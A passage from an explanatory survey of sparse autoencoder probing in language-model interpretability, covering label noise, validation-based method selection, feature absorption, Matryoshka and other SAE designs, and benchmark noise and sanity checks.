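Latent 106376 had an AUC of about 0.99 for each of three news topics. This would be impossible if the three datasets contained the same articles with different labels, because a threshold can separate only the highest or the lowest values from the rest, which leaves room for two topics at most. The researchers attribute the scores to text length, and the same latent had an AUC of 1.00 on the task of identifying short texts. The positive and negative examples for each topic evidently differed in length.

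### A latent that disagreed with the labels

Incorrect labels can also cause a mediocre score. Latent 369585, from an SAE with a million latents, had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and when the researchers looked at sentences where it contradicted the labels, many of the labels seemed to be wrong. For example, "He will can go" was labelled grammatical.

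The researchers used three language models to check 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the existing label for 25% of them. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even a perfect grammar detector would match only 75% of them. With balanced classes and evenly spread errors, its AUC would be 0.75, about the same as this latent's.

However, measured against the majority verdicts, the latent was only about as accurate overall as logistic regression on the whole vector or the original labels. It did much better than logistic regression on the sentences with disputed labels, so it must have done worse on the others. Part of its advantage on the disputed sentences may come from being unable to fit the wrong labels. A probe that had learned the original labels perfectly would get every disputed sentence wrong, so even random guessing, which would get about half of them right,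 would do better there.

The language models also made mistakes, such as rejecting "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but acceptable English. The true share of wrong labels is therefore probably below 25%, and the latent may respond to odd word order as well as to actual errors. Still, the latent led the researchers to a real problem with the dataset, although they later found that logistic regression on the whole vector would have done so too.

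### Choosing by validation score

To decide whether SAE probes are worth having, the researchers picked the method with the highest validation AUC on each dataset, then measured that method's AUC on test data. They compared the results of choosing from five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, with the results of choosing from those five plus SAE probes.

Under this rule, adding a candidate probe can lower the test AUC. Suppose an ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. The rule picks the SAE probe, and the test AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.88. If the rule instead picked the probe with the highest test AUC, adding a candidate could never lower the result, and almost any new method would appear to help.

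With plenty of balanced training data, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no consistent gain when training examples were scarce or when one class was much more common than the other. These probes used 16 or 128 latents, and probes that used only one generally did even worse.

The rule works only when the validation data resemble the data the probe will be used on. For texts in a new language, or for training data with deliberately corrupted labels, the researchers dropped the rule and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both cases.

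They also showed how a weak comparison can make SAE probes look better. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used every token and the ordinary methods still used only the last. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods used every token too.

### Feature absorption

Latent 122774 failed on a kind of text missing from its training data, but a latent can also fail on particular words that look no different from the ones it detects. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption* when they looked for latents that represent the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2 2B, which can name a word's first letter when given a few examples in the prompt.

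In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words that start with S, but on "short", latent 1085 fired instead. Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. The damage almost disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of latent 1085 that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, so the latent for "short" was also supplying the information about its first letter, which they call feature absorption.

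Absorption happens because it saves activity. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE could give each direction its own latent, or it could make the "short" latent point along s + w and switch off the S latent whenever "short" appears:

| Word | Vector | S latent, separate | "Short" latent, separate | S latent, absorbed | "Short" latent, absorbed |
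|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| short | s + w | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Both solutions rebuild the vectors exactly. But for "short" the total activity is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with absorption, so the penalty favours absorption. The S latent's encoder only has to read along s − w to switch off for "short", since this gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

Absorption can happen whenever one property implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

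A high score can hide absorption. If a latent fires on 95% of S words and on nothing else, its F1 score is 0.97, and a list of its strongest activations contains only S words. But it misses the same words every time rather than at random, so it could fail on far more than 5% of the S words in a text that uses one of those words often.

To measure the problem, Chanin and colleagues define

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the linear probe classifies correctly

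A word counts as absorbed if none of the letter's main latents fire, the probe still detects the letter, and one other latent that points partly in the probe's direction has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The definition excludes cases where several latents together produce the effect or the main latent fires only weakly, so the true rate is probably higher. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and when fewer latents were active at once. A larger dictionary therefore gives a search more candidates, but its general latents are more likely to miss some of the cases they should cover.

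### What newer designs changed

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It trains nested dictionaries together. Each one includes the latents of the smaller ones and has to rebuild the vector on its own. If the smallest dictionary contains the S latent but not the "short" latent, it has to rebuild "short" without the "short" latent, so switching off the S latent would increase the error.

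*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that this design cut the absorption score for first letters on Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity. However, the SAE explained two percentage points less of the variation in the model's vectors. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs on a common set of tests. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both absorption and one-latent probing.

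*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a side effect of nesting. An SAE with fewer latents than features tends to mix correlated features into one latent, because reconstructing both approximately leaves a smaller error than reconstructing one exactly. The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, so they are prone to this. Their latents may have fewer gaps but respond to a blend of properties.

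Other designs reduce absorption without nesting. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty to BatchTopK, a standard design that has an absorption score of 0.199 on Gemma 2 2B without the penalty. A moderate penalty lowers the score to 0.059 without worsening the study's measures of interpretability and of how well the SAE preserves the model's output. The strongest penalty lowers it to 0.043 but makes both slightly worse. SAEs without these remedies have scored both 0.199 and 0.49, depending on the details of the SAE and the test, so comparisons across studies mean little.

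The largest reported gain in one-latent probing comes from *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026). In a standard encoder, a longer input vector produces larger activations even if its direction stays the same. The paper's encoder relies instead on the angle between the input and each latent's direction. This raised the average score of the best single latent on eight datasets from 0.667 to 0.808, with almost no change in how well the SAE rebuilt the vectors. But a typical latent was no easier to describe. Language models that read descriptions of the latents predicted their activity no better than before.

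### Noise and random dictionaries

Many reported improvements are much smaller than this and may not be real. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same tests on the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed. The usual one-latent test, which uses five datasets, gave an average accuracy of 0.722, and a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.035. A version based on the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gave 0.763 and needed a difference of only 0.004.

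Retraining the SAE adds more noise. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one design's accuracy on the 113 datasets had a standard deviation of 0.004 across five training runs, compared with 0.001 when Chanin repeated the test on a fixed SAE. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, a different one scored highest on the usual one-latent test for each seed.

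Latents also change between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAEs with identical settings and training data can learn substantially different dictionaries, so a second run might contain no counterpart to a latent like 122774. The paper's method computes latents separately for each input, without an encoder, and its dictionaries agreed 17.6% better between runs than the average of six SAE designs.

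Some of a latent's score may not depend on what the SAE learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which part of the network kept its random starting weights. In one comparison, a fully trained SAE and one with a random decoder both had a one-latent accuracy of 0.70, and one with random encoder directions reached 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. They conclude that a large dictionary can inflate these scores, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. Such a match can still work on new examples, because a random direction often carries a little information about a concept, and the best of 73,728 can carry a good deal.

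With artificial data, researchers know the true features, so they can measure how far SAEs fall short. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes on the original vectors detected the features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88. The vectors therefore contained linearly accessible information that the SAE's latents did not fully isolate.
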